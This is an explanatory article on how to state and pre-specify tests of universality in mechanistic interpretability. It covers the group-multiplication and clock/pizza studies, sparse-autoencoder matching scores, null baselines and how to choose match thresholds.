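# Pre-specified tests for whether neural networks share features and circuits

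## What a universality claim is and why it has been hard to refute

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine learning research that explains what a neural network does by describing the computation inside it. Training sets a network's weights, the numbers that govern how strongly one unit acts on the next, and researchers have to work out afterwards what those numbers do. Most of this work concerns one network at a time. A universality claim is the broader claim that a stated population of separately trained networks shares a particular feature or circuit, so that what researchers learned by studying one network holds for the others too.

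### Features, circuits, seeds and sparse autoencoders

When a network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents in those numbers. Researchers usually model a feature as a direction, meaning a fixed weighted combination of a layer's units that takes a high value when the property is present. The standard example comes from *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay based mostly on the image classifier InceptionV1. Some units in an early layer of that network are curve detectors, which respond to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of about 60 pixels. Each detector responds to a different orientation, so as a curve rotates, one detector stops responding and the detector for the next orientation starts.

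A circuit is a set of network components and connections that together carry out an identifiable computation. For example, a simple circuit in InceptionV1 detects cars. A unit takes input from window and wheel features in earlier layers, with weights that favour windows at the top of its receptive field and wheels at the bottom.

The seed is the random starting point of a training run. Two copies of a digit-reading network, trained on the same images with the same code but different seeds, might read digits equally well and still have quite different weights. Models that differ only in seed share architecture and data, so they are the most favourable case for universality.

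Single units often make poor features. One unit in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, which have nothing obvious in common. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network packs more features into a layer than the layer has units by letting their directions overlap. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that tries to undo this packing. It rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. In the standard version, an encoder turns the activations *h* into a longer list of coefficients *z*, a decoder *D* rebuilds *h* from *z*, and training minimises the average of

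‖*h* − *D*(*z*)‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁

over a large body of text or images. The left-hand term penalises bad reconstructions. The right-hand term penalises the total size of the coefficients and so pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the balance. For a layer of 1,000 units and a dictionary of 16,000 directions, an SAE might rewrite the activations at the word "Paris" as a sum of thirty directions, one of which is active on capital cities and another on places in France.

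An SAE is a trained network with its own seed. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that SAE training is sensitive to initialisation, the strength of the sparsity penalty and how the decoder is normalised. If the dictionaries of two models differ, the models themselves may differ, or only the SAEs may. The survey also defines "feature" more strictly than the 2020 essay did. A direction counts as a feature only if it predicts a concept and changing the direction affects the behaviour that goes with that concept.

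### The 2020 claim and its strong and weak forms

*Zoom In* defined universality as the claim that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." This was the last of three claims the essay labelled speculative. Olah and colleagues compared them with Theodor Schwann's three claims about cells from 1839, the last of which turned out to be badly wrong. They called their evidence for universality "anecdotal". They had seen curve detectors, and detectors for boundaries between fine and coarse texture, in four families of vision model (AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a residual network). Some low-level features also appeared in models trained on photographs of places instead of the usual ImageNet pictures.

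They also said that better evidence would require researchers to characterise several features, show that those features form in many models, and then find the same structure of weights between them in each model. Correlated activity would not be enough, because a detector for fur texture and a detector for a dog's body will be active on many of the same photographs even though they are different features.

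The sentence does not say how alike "analogous" features must be or which models it covers. "Across models and tasks" also combines two questions, whether patterns recur in different networks and whether they recur within one network, as when it reuses a component for two tasks. The Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series of interpretability papers, uses "motif" for a pattern that repeats within a network and "universality" for one that repeats across networks. Later wordings are not much more precise. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026), a preprint, says that networks with comparable training data converge on a common set of concepts and circuits. Barez and colleagues write that independently trained models "tend to" develop "similar" representations or algorithms, to a degree that depends on size, architecture and data. It is hard to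 think of an experiment that could contradict this claim.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, studied small networks trained on a family of algebra problems and distinguished two forms of the hypothesis. Strong universality holds that the same features and circuits arise in all models trained in similar ways. Weak universality holds that models share underlying principles but that each model implements them somewhat arbitrarily. In their experiments, each network learned its own selection of circuits from a common set of possible ones. They counted their results as evidence for the weak form and against the strong one.

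The meanings of the two labels have since changed. Barez and colleagues use weak universality to mean that models converge on algorithms or recurring patterns of computation, even if they encode them differently, and strong universality to mean that the internal representations themselves approach a shared canonical form. Their survey lists features and circuits that recur across models as support for the weak form. Under the 2023 definitions, a feature that recurred in every similarly trained model would be evidence for the strong form. Two people can therefore agree on every measurement but disagree about whether strong universality has any support.

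The truth of the universality claim affects how much work researchers have to repeat for each new model. If the claim holds in its strongest sense, Olah and colleagues suggest, the field could compile something like a periodic table of visual features and look for its entries in each new model. If it is mostly false, they write, researchers would have to focus on a few especially important models and "hope they stop changing every year". Chughtai and colleagues argue that universality would let researchers apply findings from small, tractable models to the large ones in actual use, and that without it, effort should shift to automated methods that work on the large models directly. Universality also affects whether safety tools built on one model's internals will still work when a successor replaces it.

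### Why neither side has had to give way

A claim about one circuit in one network is fairly easy to refute. *Zoom In* points out that someone who understands the circuit should be able to predict what an edit to its weights will do. If the prediction is wrong, so is the claim. A claim about many networks cannot be tested this way until someone specifies which networks it covers and what would count as the same circuit in another network.

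A researcher who believes in universality may search a new model for a known feature and find no match. They can reply that the SAE missed the feature, that the new model spreads the property over several directions, or that the model is too small to have learned it. A sceptic who sees a close match can reply that the two features merely correlate, as features for fur and dogs would, or that the models are so similar that a match is weak evidence about networks in general. Each of these replies is sometimes correct, so none can be ruled out in advance, but together they let either side explain away any result.

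Weak universality is also hard to refute because, when a network turns out to use an unfamiliar circuit, a defender can add that circuit to the shared set and keep the claim. This wasn't possible in the 2023 toy problem, where the full list of possible circuits was known from mathematics beforehand, but nobody has such a list for a language model.

Researchers usually settle at least five choices in a comparison of this kind, and they can settle any of them after seeing results:

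- The similarity measure. Two features can count as alike because they are active on the same inputs, because the same few examples excite them most, or because changing them has the same effect on the output. A high score on one measure does not guarantee a high score on another.
- The match threshold, the score above which two features count as the same.
- The models. "Trained in similar ways" could mean a different seed, a different size or a different data set.
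- The labels. Somebody has to describe what each feature responds to, and a person who expects two features to match will find it easy to give them one description.
- The level of description at which two mechanisms count as the same: the neuron, the SAE feature, a group of features, or the whole algorithm.

The level of description probably causes the most trouble, since published results already point in different directions depending on it. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) cites a finding that only 1–5% of neurons are universal across GPT-2 models with different random starting weights. It also cites studies that found SAE features to be highly similar across models of different architectures and sizes. The review suggests that neurons with several meanings may have hidden the shared features. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026),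 in the preprint *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, describe a similar split within SAEs, where individual features can be unstable across independent training runs while the subspaces they jointly span stay reproducible. They recommend treating the level of description as a hypothesis in its own right instead of assuming that the level where a method worked is the right one.

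An extreme choice of level can guarantee either verdict. At the coarsest level, two networks that solve a task equally well match because they compute roughly the same function. At the finest level, the individual weight, two networks trained from different seeds will practically never match. Reviews can also reach opposite verdicts on a single experiment. The *Practical Review* summarises the 2023 algebra result as showing that networks do not develop similar representations and circuits, while another review, *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), treats it as evidence for weak universality. Both summaries are defensible because they describe different levels.

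### One invented result, two verdicts

A hypothetical team finds an SAE feature for legal language in a small language model, the source model. The team looks for it in five target models: three that differ from the source only in random seed, one that is larger, and one trained mainly on computer code. For each target, the team records two numbers. The first is the correlation between the source feature's activity and the best weighted combination of five features in the target. The second is how many of the 50 passages that most strongly activate the source feature are also among the top 50 for the best single feature in the target.

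| Target model (invented data) | Correlation, best five features combined | Top-50 passages shared, best single feature |
|---|---|---|
| Second seed | 0.91 | 30 |
| Third seed | 0.90 | 22 |
| Fourth seed | 0.88 | 15 |
| Larger model | 0.86 | 9 |
| Model trained on code | 0.52 | 2 |

Networks spread concepts over several directions, so a team compares groups of features, using correlation with a threshold of 0.8. It leaves out a code model because universality only concerns models with similar training data. A colleague who knows which features belong together reads the top passages and labels all of them "legal language". The feature appears in all four models, and the team reports that it is universal.

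Another team gets the same data. It compares single features because it takes a feature to be a single direction. It judges matches by shared passages, because moderate correlations can come from loosely related features, and requires more than half of the passages to be shared. It keeps all five models because it thinks a universal feature should still appear when the data changes. Its labeller, who does not know which features are candidate matches, writes "contracts" for the source feature and for the second seed, "court rulings" for the third, and "formal use of the word *shall*" for the fourth. The team finds the feature in one model out of five and reports that it depends on the seed.

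Neither team fabricated anything, and each choice is defensible. But even if each of the five choices had only two options, the same data set would allow 32 analyses, and a reader of either paper sees only one.

### Fixing the rule before the result

Psychologists ran into this problem earlier. In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) use "researcher degrees of freedom" for the decisions researchers make while collecting and analysing data, such as when to stop collecting, which observations to drop and which measures to combine. To show what these decisions can do, they had 20 undergraduates listen to either "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles or an instrumental piece. Using real data and a legitimate statistical test that adjusted for the ages of the students' fathers, they found that the Beatles group was nearly a year and a half younger, by date of birth,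 than the other group (p = .040).

For each scenario, they simulated 15,000 random datasets with no real effect and counted how often at least one of several reasonable analyses crossed the conventional significance threshold, which is meant to limit false positives to 5%. Choosing between two outcome measures and their average raised the rate to 9.5%. Being able to add ten observations per group after a first look raised it to 7.7%, choosing whether and how to control for gender raised it to 11.7%, and being able to drop one of three conditions raised it to 12.6%. Combining all four raised it to 60.7%. They argue that this can happen without bad intent, as long as the right decision is ambiguous and researchers want a particular result.

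Researchers who test universality can make very similar choices. They can choose among similarity measures instead of outcome measures, drop models instead of conditions, and train extra seeds until the pattern looks right. The 60.7% figure does not carry over, because it comes from a simulated psychology experiment with a standard significance test. Psychologists are also mostly under pressure to find an effect, whereas either side in a dispute about universality may want a particular result.

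The remedy is a pre-specified criterion, a pass or fail rule that researchers fix before they see the data it will judge. For example, the rule might be "the feature counts as shared if at least four of these five models contain a single feature that has more than 25 of its top 50 passages in common with it". If a team records the rule only in private, outsiders have to take its word that the rule was set in advance and followed. A pre-registration is a dated public record of the hypotheses, criteria and analysis that researchers make before they see the data. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2018), looking back on their earlier paper, value pre-registration because others can verify it and because it lets researchers run an unusual analysis without arousing suspicion. Researchers may still explore the data however they like, provided that readers can tell the planned analyses from the rest.

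Pre-registering a criterion does not make it sensible, since a team could register a threshold so low that unrelated features would pass. Researchers may also have seen the data before registering, which is a bigger problem in interpretability than in most experimental psychology. Psychologists usually register a plan before the participants have done anything, but many neural networks are already public, and anyone can inspect their activations. A time stamp on a plan to compare published models therefore cannot prove that the researchers had not already looked at them. For researchers who work with existing data, the 2018 paper recommends full disclosure and a demonstration that the result holds under many other, equally valid analyses.

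## Stating a claim so that it can fail

If a claim is vague, researchers can fix every threshold in advance and still not learn whether it is true. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argue that vague claims have held back interpretability in general. Their main criticism is that researchers seldom state hypotheses that a result could contradict. They also argue that pictures of what a neuron responds to give people a feeling of understanding even when the pictures are inaccurate, and that researchers often don't check that a method reflects how the network works. They add that researchers often inspect a few examples instead of measuring, which makes cherry-picking easy, and rarely test whether an explanation helps the people who read it.

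Saliency maps, which are heat maps meant to mark the parts of an image that led a network to its decision, show how this goes wrong. Leavitt and Morcos cite a 2018 experiment by Adebayo and colleagues, who replaced all of a network's trained weights with random ones and found that many saliency methods still produced nearly the same map. The maps often resembled the output of a simple edge detector, which doesn't use the network at all. They had looked right because people find edges striking.

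### Four versions of one hypothesis

Leavitt and Morcos show how to repair a vague claim, using an example about feature-selective neurons, which respond much more strongly to one property of the input than to others. They state the claim in four versions, from very weak to strong.

The very weak version of the hypothesis is that selective neurons are "the foundation" of how deep networks function. No experiment could contradict this, because nobody has said what being a foundation involves. The weak version predicts that if selectivity is important, researchers will find selective neurons. This prediction could fail, but finding selective neurons would be little evidence that selectivity is important. Some neurons will look selective by chance, the hypothesis doesn't specify how many, and a network could contain selective neurons that contribute nothing.

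The average version makes a causal claim. If selectivity is necessary for the highest test accuracy, then ablating selective neurons (setting their activity to zero) should lower accuracy. The strong version adds a quantitative prediction and a rival hypothesis. It predicts that ablating neurons selective for curves should lower accuracy on images of round objects, with larger drops for more selective neurons. The rival hypothesis is that networks rely more on features spread across many neurons. If so, removing a direction that represents curves but doesn't line up with any single neuron should lower accuracy more than ablating single neurons. The two experiments together can therefore support either hypothesis, depending on the results.

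Even the strong version doesn't specify which networks it covers or how large the drop must be. It also goes slightly beyond what ablation can show. Leavitt and Morcos point out that ablation can't show whether a network needed to learn selective neurons, because the rest of the network developed with those neurons in place. In separate work, they penalised selectivity during training, and the networks mostly performed well without it. The same caution applies to universality, since a hundred models could all use a feature that none of them needed to learn.

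### The same four steps for a universality claim

The invented legal-language feature, which one team called universal and another called seed-dependent, can go through the same steps:

- Very weak: language models converge on similar ways of representing legal text. "Similar" could cover almost any result.
- Weak: if the feature is universal, other models will contain a legal-language feature. One find in one model would seem to confirm this, and defenders could blame the SAE for any failed search.
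- Average: if newly trained models share the feature, each will contain an SAE feature that is active on the same passages, and ablating it will make the model worse at predicting legal text. This names an experiment, but it doesn't specify which models count or how close the match must be.
- Strong: the claim has the five parts in the table below.

| Part of the claim | Strong version (invented) |
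|---|---|
| Population | Models with the source model's architecture and training data, trained from new seeds |
| Feature | One named SAE feature in the source model, with its 50 most activating passages on record |
| What counts as the same | A single target feature that shares more than 25 of those passages, regardless of its place in the dictionary or its scale, but with no rotation allowed. Ablating it must hurt predictions of legal text more than ablating a random, equally active feature does |
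| Share of models | At least 16 of 20 |
| Rival hypothesis | The models share a group of directions for legal text, but each SAE divides the group up differently. At most 7 of 20 models will have a single matching feature, but at least 16 will match as a group if rotation is allowed |

The third row has to specify which differences don't matter. The units in a layer have no natural order, so swapping two units along with their connections (a permutation) doesn't change what the network computes. Scaling doesn't either in networks that use ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. For example, doubling a unit's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights leaves the output unchanged. Rotation mixes units together and usually changes what a ReLU layer computes. Allowing rotation therefore makes the claim easier to satisfy and affects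 where the match threshold should be.

The rival hypothesis is realistic, since Hu and colleagues describe SAE features that change between training runs while the subspaces they span stay the same. Without a rival, a failed match would show only that something went wrong. Here, a result between 8 and 15 matches supports neither hypothesis. The claim is stated as a count in a sample of fixed size because "80% of models" would leave room for argument about samples that fall below 80%. If the true share were exactly 80%, a sample of 20 models would contain fewer than 16 matches more than a third of the time.

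### Permutations, matrices and cosets

Even when a team fills in all five parts, the answer can depend on the level of description. The clearest examples come from small networks trained on algebra, where researchers know the task completely.

A group is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them into a third, in which one element changes nothing and every element can be undone. The 120 rearrangements of five objects form the group S₅, where combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other. Chughtai and colleagues trained networks to take two elements of a group and output their combination. They used seven groups: addition on clocks with 113 and 118 hours, the symmetries of regular polygons with 59 and 61 sides, the rearrangements of five and of six objects, and the rearrangements of five objects that take an even number of swaps. For each group they trained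 two kinds of network, one with a single hidden layer and a transformer (the architecture behind modern language models), from four seeds each, for a total of 56 networks. For S₅ they also trained the one-hidden-layer network from 50 seeds.

"A Toy Model of Universality: Reverse Engineering How Networks Learn Group Operations" concluded that all the networks it studied, which were trained to combine two elements of a group, multiply matrices. A representation assigns each group element *g* a matrix ρ(*g*) so that multiplying matrices matches combining elements, ρ(*a*)ρ(*b*) = ρ(*ab*). Each group has a fixed list of basic representations. On this account, a network looks up ρ(*a*) and ρ(*b*), multiplies them, and scores every possible answer *c* by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(*ab*)ρ(*c*⁻¹). The trace is largest when this product is the identity matrix, as it is when *c*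 = *ab*, so the correct answer scores highest.

Both the number of representations that networks learned and which ones they learned varied with the seed. Across the 50 S₅ runs, networks most often learned a one-dimensional representation and a particular four-dimensional one, learned three others less often, and never learned the six-dimensional one. This variation was the paper's evidence against strong universality.

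In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with 128 networks trained on S₅ and 100 on S₆, the group for six objects, and concluded that the networks had learned a different algorithm. Sorting the 120 rearrangements of five objects by which object ends up in first place gives five classes of 24, which are examples of cosets. Almost every neuron responded with nearly the same strength to all members of a coset. Many of the neurons roughly detect that a given object is not in a given place, and the network combines them to identify the answer.

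Stander and colleagues found no sign of matrix multiplication except in the one-dimensional case, where the matrices are single numbers. They showed that the network's scores would also correlate with the traces under their account. Their account, unlike the matrix account, also predicted an odd result. When they replaced ReLU with the absolute value, which should make each coset detector cleaner, the networks' error fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³.

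Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, then argued that both teams had found real patterns in individual neurons but had not fully explained how the neurons work together. They turned each explanation into a program that proves a minimum accuracy for a network without trying every input. On 100 new S₅ networks, the coset explanation did not guarantee an accuracy above 0% for any of them. Their own explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks, in about a third of the time needed to check every input. They claim to understand only about half of the networks.

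A poor guarantee does not necessarily mean that an explanation is wrong, since translating the explanation into a proof may lose information. Passing a set of causal tests does not show that an explanation is right, either. Stander and colleagues' interventions gave results in the same direction as before when repeated on a network that the coset account could not describe.

Chughtai and colleagues based weak universality on the finding that all their networks share the matrix algorithm. If Stander and colleagues are right, the networks do not use that algorithm, and a claim that named it would have failed. Weak universality would survive, because the networks would share coset circuits instead. Wu and colleagues' results show more directly that the outcome of a test depends on the level at which the claim is stated. All 100 networks they examined had both of the earlier patterns in their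 individual neurons, but only about half fitted their description of the whole circuit. These results support a universality claim about neurons but contradict one about circuits.

Some of the variation between seeds is also less arbitrary than it first appeared. Wu and colleagues explain why networks learn one four-dimensional representation of S₅ more often than another by the size of the smallest complete circuit, which takes 25 neurons for the more common representation and 100 for the other. A claim that a certain share of models will learn a given representation might therefore hold even if individual seeds differ.

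### The clock and the pizza

A similar dispute concerns modular addition, which is addition on a clock with *n* hours. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026), a preprint, lists seven studies in which networks trained on this task arranged the numbers in a circle. The number *a* sits at the angle θₐ = 2π*fa*/*n*, where the frequency *f* is the whole number of times the numbers go round the circle. A network typically uses several frequencies.

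In 2023, Nanda and colleagues reported a transformer that adds the angles of its two inputs, which gives the point (cos(θₐ + θ_b), sin(θₐ + θ_b)). Later that year Zhong, Liu and colleagues, in *The Clock and the Pizza*, called this algorithm the Clock and described another, the Pizza, which takes the midpoint of the two input points:

cos((θₐ − θ_b)/2) × (cos((θₐ + θ_b)/2), sin((θₐ + θ_b)/2))

The bracket on the right depends only on the sum of the inputs. The factor in front depends on how far apart they are. When the two points lie opposite each other, this factor is zero, so the midpoint falls at the centre and carries no information about the sum. Zhong and colleagues found Pizzas in transformers that had to attend equally to both inputs, and Clocks in transformers that could learn where to attend. Some networks contained both. Because all the networks were trained on the same task, this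 looked like a counterexample to universality.

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argued that networks with Clocks and networks with Pizzas use the same overall algorithm. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which shows how to recover a number from its remainders. For example, if a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and of 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each remainder narrows the answer down to a coset, the set of numbers that share that remainder, and the two cosets have only one member in common. McCracken and colleagues say that networks do this approximately. The neurons for each frequency raise the scores of a set of numbers near the correct answer, called an approximate coset, and the correct answer scores highest once the network adds up several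 frequencies. A network can use either a Clock or a Pizza for each frequency.

In their follow-up, *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) disputed that the Clock and the Pizza differ at all in practice. They downloaded one trained network of each kind from Zhong and colleagues' collection and compared the inputs to the neurons in the layer after attention. In both networks, two directions accounted for more than 99% of the variation, and the inputs, plotted as points, formed the same disc. In a simpler network that receives the two numbers side by side, the points needed four directions and formed a torus, the surface of a doughnut.

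| Level of description | Do Clock and Pizza networks match? |
|---|---|
| Frequencies used | No, the choice varies between training runs |
| Computation for one frequency | No, according to Zhong and colleagues; yes, according to Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues |
| Response of single neurons after attention | Yes, nearly all add a wave in *a* to a wave in *b* |
| Algorithm of the whole network | Yes, according to McCracken and colleagues |
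| Task | Yes, by design |

### Discovery or retreat

Is the 2025 result a discovery about networks, or a retreat to a claim that is harder to refute? The best argument for a discovery is that the new account made a numerical prediction. McCracken and colleagues proved that if a network uses *m* randomly chosen frequencies and

*m* > (2 ln *n* − 2 ln(2 − 2*p*)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1),

then with probability at least *p* the correct answer outscores every other answer by more than δ*m*. With *p* = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, four frequencies are enough for a clock with 59 hours, and eight are enough for one with 5,900. Networks should therefore need only about log *n* frequencies. McCracken and colleagues counted the frequencies in Clocks, Pizzas and plain feed-forward networks over a wide range of clock sizes, and the counts followed a logarithmic curve closely. They could have grown in proportion to *n* instead,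 as they do in some simpler networks. The shared disc also counts in favour of a discovery, because it restores a match at the same level where Zhong and colleagues had reported a difference.

One reason to see the claim as a retreat is that it replaced a stricter one. McCracken and colleagues say that they first expected networks to use the exact Chinese remainder theorem, and that they widened the idea of a coset when many of the learned frequencies didn't correspond to exact cosets. Under the new definition, an approximate coset may extend up to *n* steps in either direction, so it can include every number on the clock. An appendix to the paper notes that any neuron with a wave-shaped response satisfies the theorem about approximate cosets, so the theorem rules out little that the wave shape doesn't already rule out.

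McCracken and colleagues also place their algorithm at what the neuroscientist David Marr called the computational level. That level concerns only the problem a system solves, so any networks that solve the same problem are guaranteed to match there. The label may just be loose, because the algorithm is more specific than the task. The treatment of exceptions is a clearer sign of retreat. Networks with a single hidden layer and no trainable input layer learn about *n*/2 frequencies instead of log *n*. The logarithmic prediction excludes these networks, and McCracken and colleagues say they don't know why the networks differ. Similarly, the "class of manifolds" that Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues call universal includes both the disc and the torus, so the network that failed to match the others still counts as a success.

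Each reading is right about part of the result. The logarithmic growth and the shared disc are discoveries, because the measurements could have come out otherwise. The claim that all these networks implement one abstract algorithm was fitted to known results, so it is better treated as a new hypothesis. McCracken and colleagues suggest a way to test it by conjecturing that networks trained on any group will use exact or approximate cosets. They haven't tried the groups between clock addition and permutations. Whoever tests those groups should first limit how wide an approximate coset can be and specify what kind of network would count as an exception.

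### Five ways in which mechanisms can correspond

Even at a fixed level of description, two mechanisms can be alike in one respect and different in another. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, a single-author paper, distinguishes five axes along which a claim about one model may carry over to others:

- Functional: components in each model do the same job.
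- Developmental: they appear at a similar point in training.
- Positional: they sit in the same layer, or at a similar relative depth.
- Relational: they interact with other components in the same way. For example, a head that continues repeated sequences may always depend on a head that looks at the previous token.
- Configurational: they occupy a similar region of the space of weights or activations.

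Trott considers only the functional axis strictly necessary for saying that two circuits implement the same function. The other axes provide further evidence, and a difference along one of them can be informative in itself.

Trott tested two of the axes on attention heads, the components of a transformer that gather information from earlier tokens (words or pieces of words). A "1-back" head attends mainly to the previous token. He used Pythia, a family of open language models, in four sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine seeds per size. At 16 points in training, he gave each model sentences from ten English stories and computed, for every head, the average share of attention that went to the previous token.

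The timing of strong 1-back attention was very consistent, with all four model sizes developing it after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly 2 billion tokens. The larger models developed it slightly earlier and more steeply, and reached a higher peak. The position of the heads was much less consistent. In the smallest models, they formed in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others, and there was little agreement across sizes. These 36 models would therefore pass a test of whether 1-back heads develop at about the same time, but fail a test of whether the heads sit in the same layer.

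The correlations probably overstate the agreement in timing. Training curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between models of the same size trained from different seeds, but models of different sizes reached 0.95, and curves that start low, rise once and level off will correlate strongly whatever they measure. A more convincing test would predict the step at which a new seed will develop the heads, and show that the prediction fails for other kinds of head. Trott notes that he measured only where the heads attend, so the study doesn't establish that they do the same job in each model.

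Trott's study covers a narrow population, because all the models come from one family and share their training data. He points out that the models available to researchers aren't a representative sample of possible models, since companies and laboratories build them for their own purposes. A team can test whether a claim holds for new seeds of one architecture by training more of them, but nobody knows how to draw a representative sample of language models in general.

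## Setting the match threshold in advance

The invented rule for the legal-language feature counted a match when two features shared more than 25 of their 50 most activating passages, with no reason given for choosing 25 over 10 or 40. To choose a threshold well, a team needs to know the score it would get if the two models had nothing in common, and the score it would get from measuring the same feature twice. Both depend on the kind of score, the dictionary size and the layer width, so a threshold that is strict in one study may be lax in another.

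### Three scores and what each leaves out

The match score that takes the least compute is the cosine between two features' decoder directions. A feature's decoder direction is the vector that the SAE adds to its reconstruction when the feature is active. The cosine is 1 if the two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. This score works well for two SAEs trained on one model. It is much harder to interpret across models, because separately trained models have no common order of units, and it can't be computed if the layers differ in width. It also ignores the encoder, which determines when a feature is active.

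Correlating activations avoids the problem of coordinates. A team runs both models on the same text and checks whether two features are active on the same tokens. But correlated features can still be different. A feature for fur and a feature for dogs, for example, can be correlated but have different effects on the output. The result also depends on which text the team chooses.

For the reconstruction score, a team feeds the target model's activations into the source model's SAE and computes the explained variance:

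EV = 1 − (squared error of the reconstruction) / (squared error of always guessing the average activation)

An EV of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than guessing the average, and a negative value is worse. EV tests the encoder and decoder together, but it gives one number for the whole dictionary and doesn't show which features carried over. EV can also be high when the dictionary is mostly wrong. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) trained four kinds of SAE on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real data, all four explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features and the fourth recovered 43%.

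A team also has to decide how to pair features. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) describes studies that use the nearest neighbour, the best one-to-one assignment, or optimal transport, which can divide one feature's match among several counterparts. All of these methods still need a threshold. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) assigned every feature of one SAE a unique partner in another SAE that differed only in its seed. The cosine similarities had two peaks, one for features with a close counterpart and one for "orphans" whose assigned partner was nearly unrelated. Requiring the encoder and decoder weights to give the same match doesn't remove the need for a threshold, since *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows that both can give the same partner even when it isn't very similar.

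A usable rule therefore specifies more than a single number. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives a good example for crosscoders, which are SAE variants that learn one dictionary for several models or layers. Two features match if their cosine is above 0.7, and opposite directions don't count. The comparison uses the original units of the activations and includes only features that are active on the test text. The final figure is an average over all six ordered pairs of three seeds. The order matters because most features in a small set may have matches in a larger set even if most features in the larger set have none.

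### The score when nothing is shared

A null baseline is the score that the same procedure gives when there is nothing shared to find. For cosines, the simplest one comes from random directions. If a team compares one feature with *N* random directions in a layer of *d* units, each cosine varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√*d*. The largest of *N* such values lies about √(2 ln *N*) standard deviations above zero, so the best match has a cosine of about

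√(2 ln *N* / *d*).

The formula gives a floor of 0.18 for 4,096 directions in 512 dimensions, slightly above the actual average best match of about 0.16. For 512 directions in 64 dimensions, it gives 0.44. A cut-off of 0.5 is therefore far above the floor in the wider layer but only a little above it in the narrower one.

This baseline is too easy to beat because real activations don't spread evenly over all directions. If nearly all the variation in the 512-unit layer lay within 50 dimensions, two dictionaries confined to those dimensions would have a floor of about 0.58 without sharing any features. A stricter null uses random directions with the same covariance as the activations, so that they favour the directions in which the activations vary most. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, an open language model, with the decoder frozen at random directions. One type of SAE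 reached an EV of 0.43 when the directions were evenly spread and 0.57 when they had the activations' covariance.

Two models can have covariance, input text and architecture in common without having learned the same features. Even an untrained network receives a different vector for each word, so SAEs trained on two untrained networks could easily both contain a feature for "shall". If a supposed feature for legal language only tracks that word, it will match across networks that have learned nothing. Running the whole procedure, including SAE training, on networks with random weights would show whether this happens.

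*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) makes the general case for such controls. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and standard analyses linked parts of its brain to the emotions in the pictures. In the paper's own example, a language model with random weights processed 300 sentences from film reviews, and a simple classifier trained on its activations predicted better than chance whether a sentence was positive. The paper also suggests nulls that answer narrower questions, such as randomising a single block of the network or using a checkpoint from partway through training. It calls beating such nulls "a low bar" because a result can beat all of them and still have several incompatible explanations.

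Random SAEs test a different part of the procedure, because the network is fully trained but the SAE can't learn freely. Korznikov and colleagues froze either the decoder or the encoder at random values, or kept each decoder direction at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value. The best of these restricted SAEs came close to ordinary ones on how well a language model could describe their features (0.87 against 0.90), how well single features predicted concepts (0.69 against 0.72), and editing facts in the model (0.73 against 0.72). The abstract's word "match" slightly overstates this, because ordinary SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on predicting concepts and in 20 of 30 on editing. But the gaps are small enough that a clear description or a successful edit is weak evidence that an SAE has found a feature the model uses. A matching study that relies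 on either should report the same figures for random SAEs.

### Choosing the number

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-2 models trained from five seeds. For each neuron, they took its highest correlation with any neuron in another model and subtracted a baseline, its highest correlation with any direction in a randomly rotated copy of that model's layer. They averaged this "excess correlation" over the other four models. In the medium-sized model, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (1.3%) had an excess above 0.5. The 1–5% figure for GPT-2 neurons comes from this study.

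The subtraction adjusts for neurons that would correlate highly with almost anything. But a correlation can't exceed 1, so a neuron with a baseline above 0.5 can never qualify, even if the other model contains an exact copy of it. A rotated layer also still contains all the information in the original, so the baseline includes whatever the models share across groups of neurons. The criterion is a good test of whether individual neurons match, but a low count doesn't show that the models have few features in common.

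Gurnee and colleagues wrote that there is "no principled threshold" for calling a neuron universal. A year later, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) used their threshold of 0.5 to label neurons in smaller GPT-2 models. Similarly, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, took their default cosine threshold of 0.7 from Paulo and Belrose. A borrowed threshold can't have been tuned to the new data, but it comes from layers and dictionaries of other sizes, where it may have been stricter or laxer.

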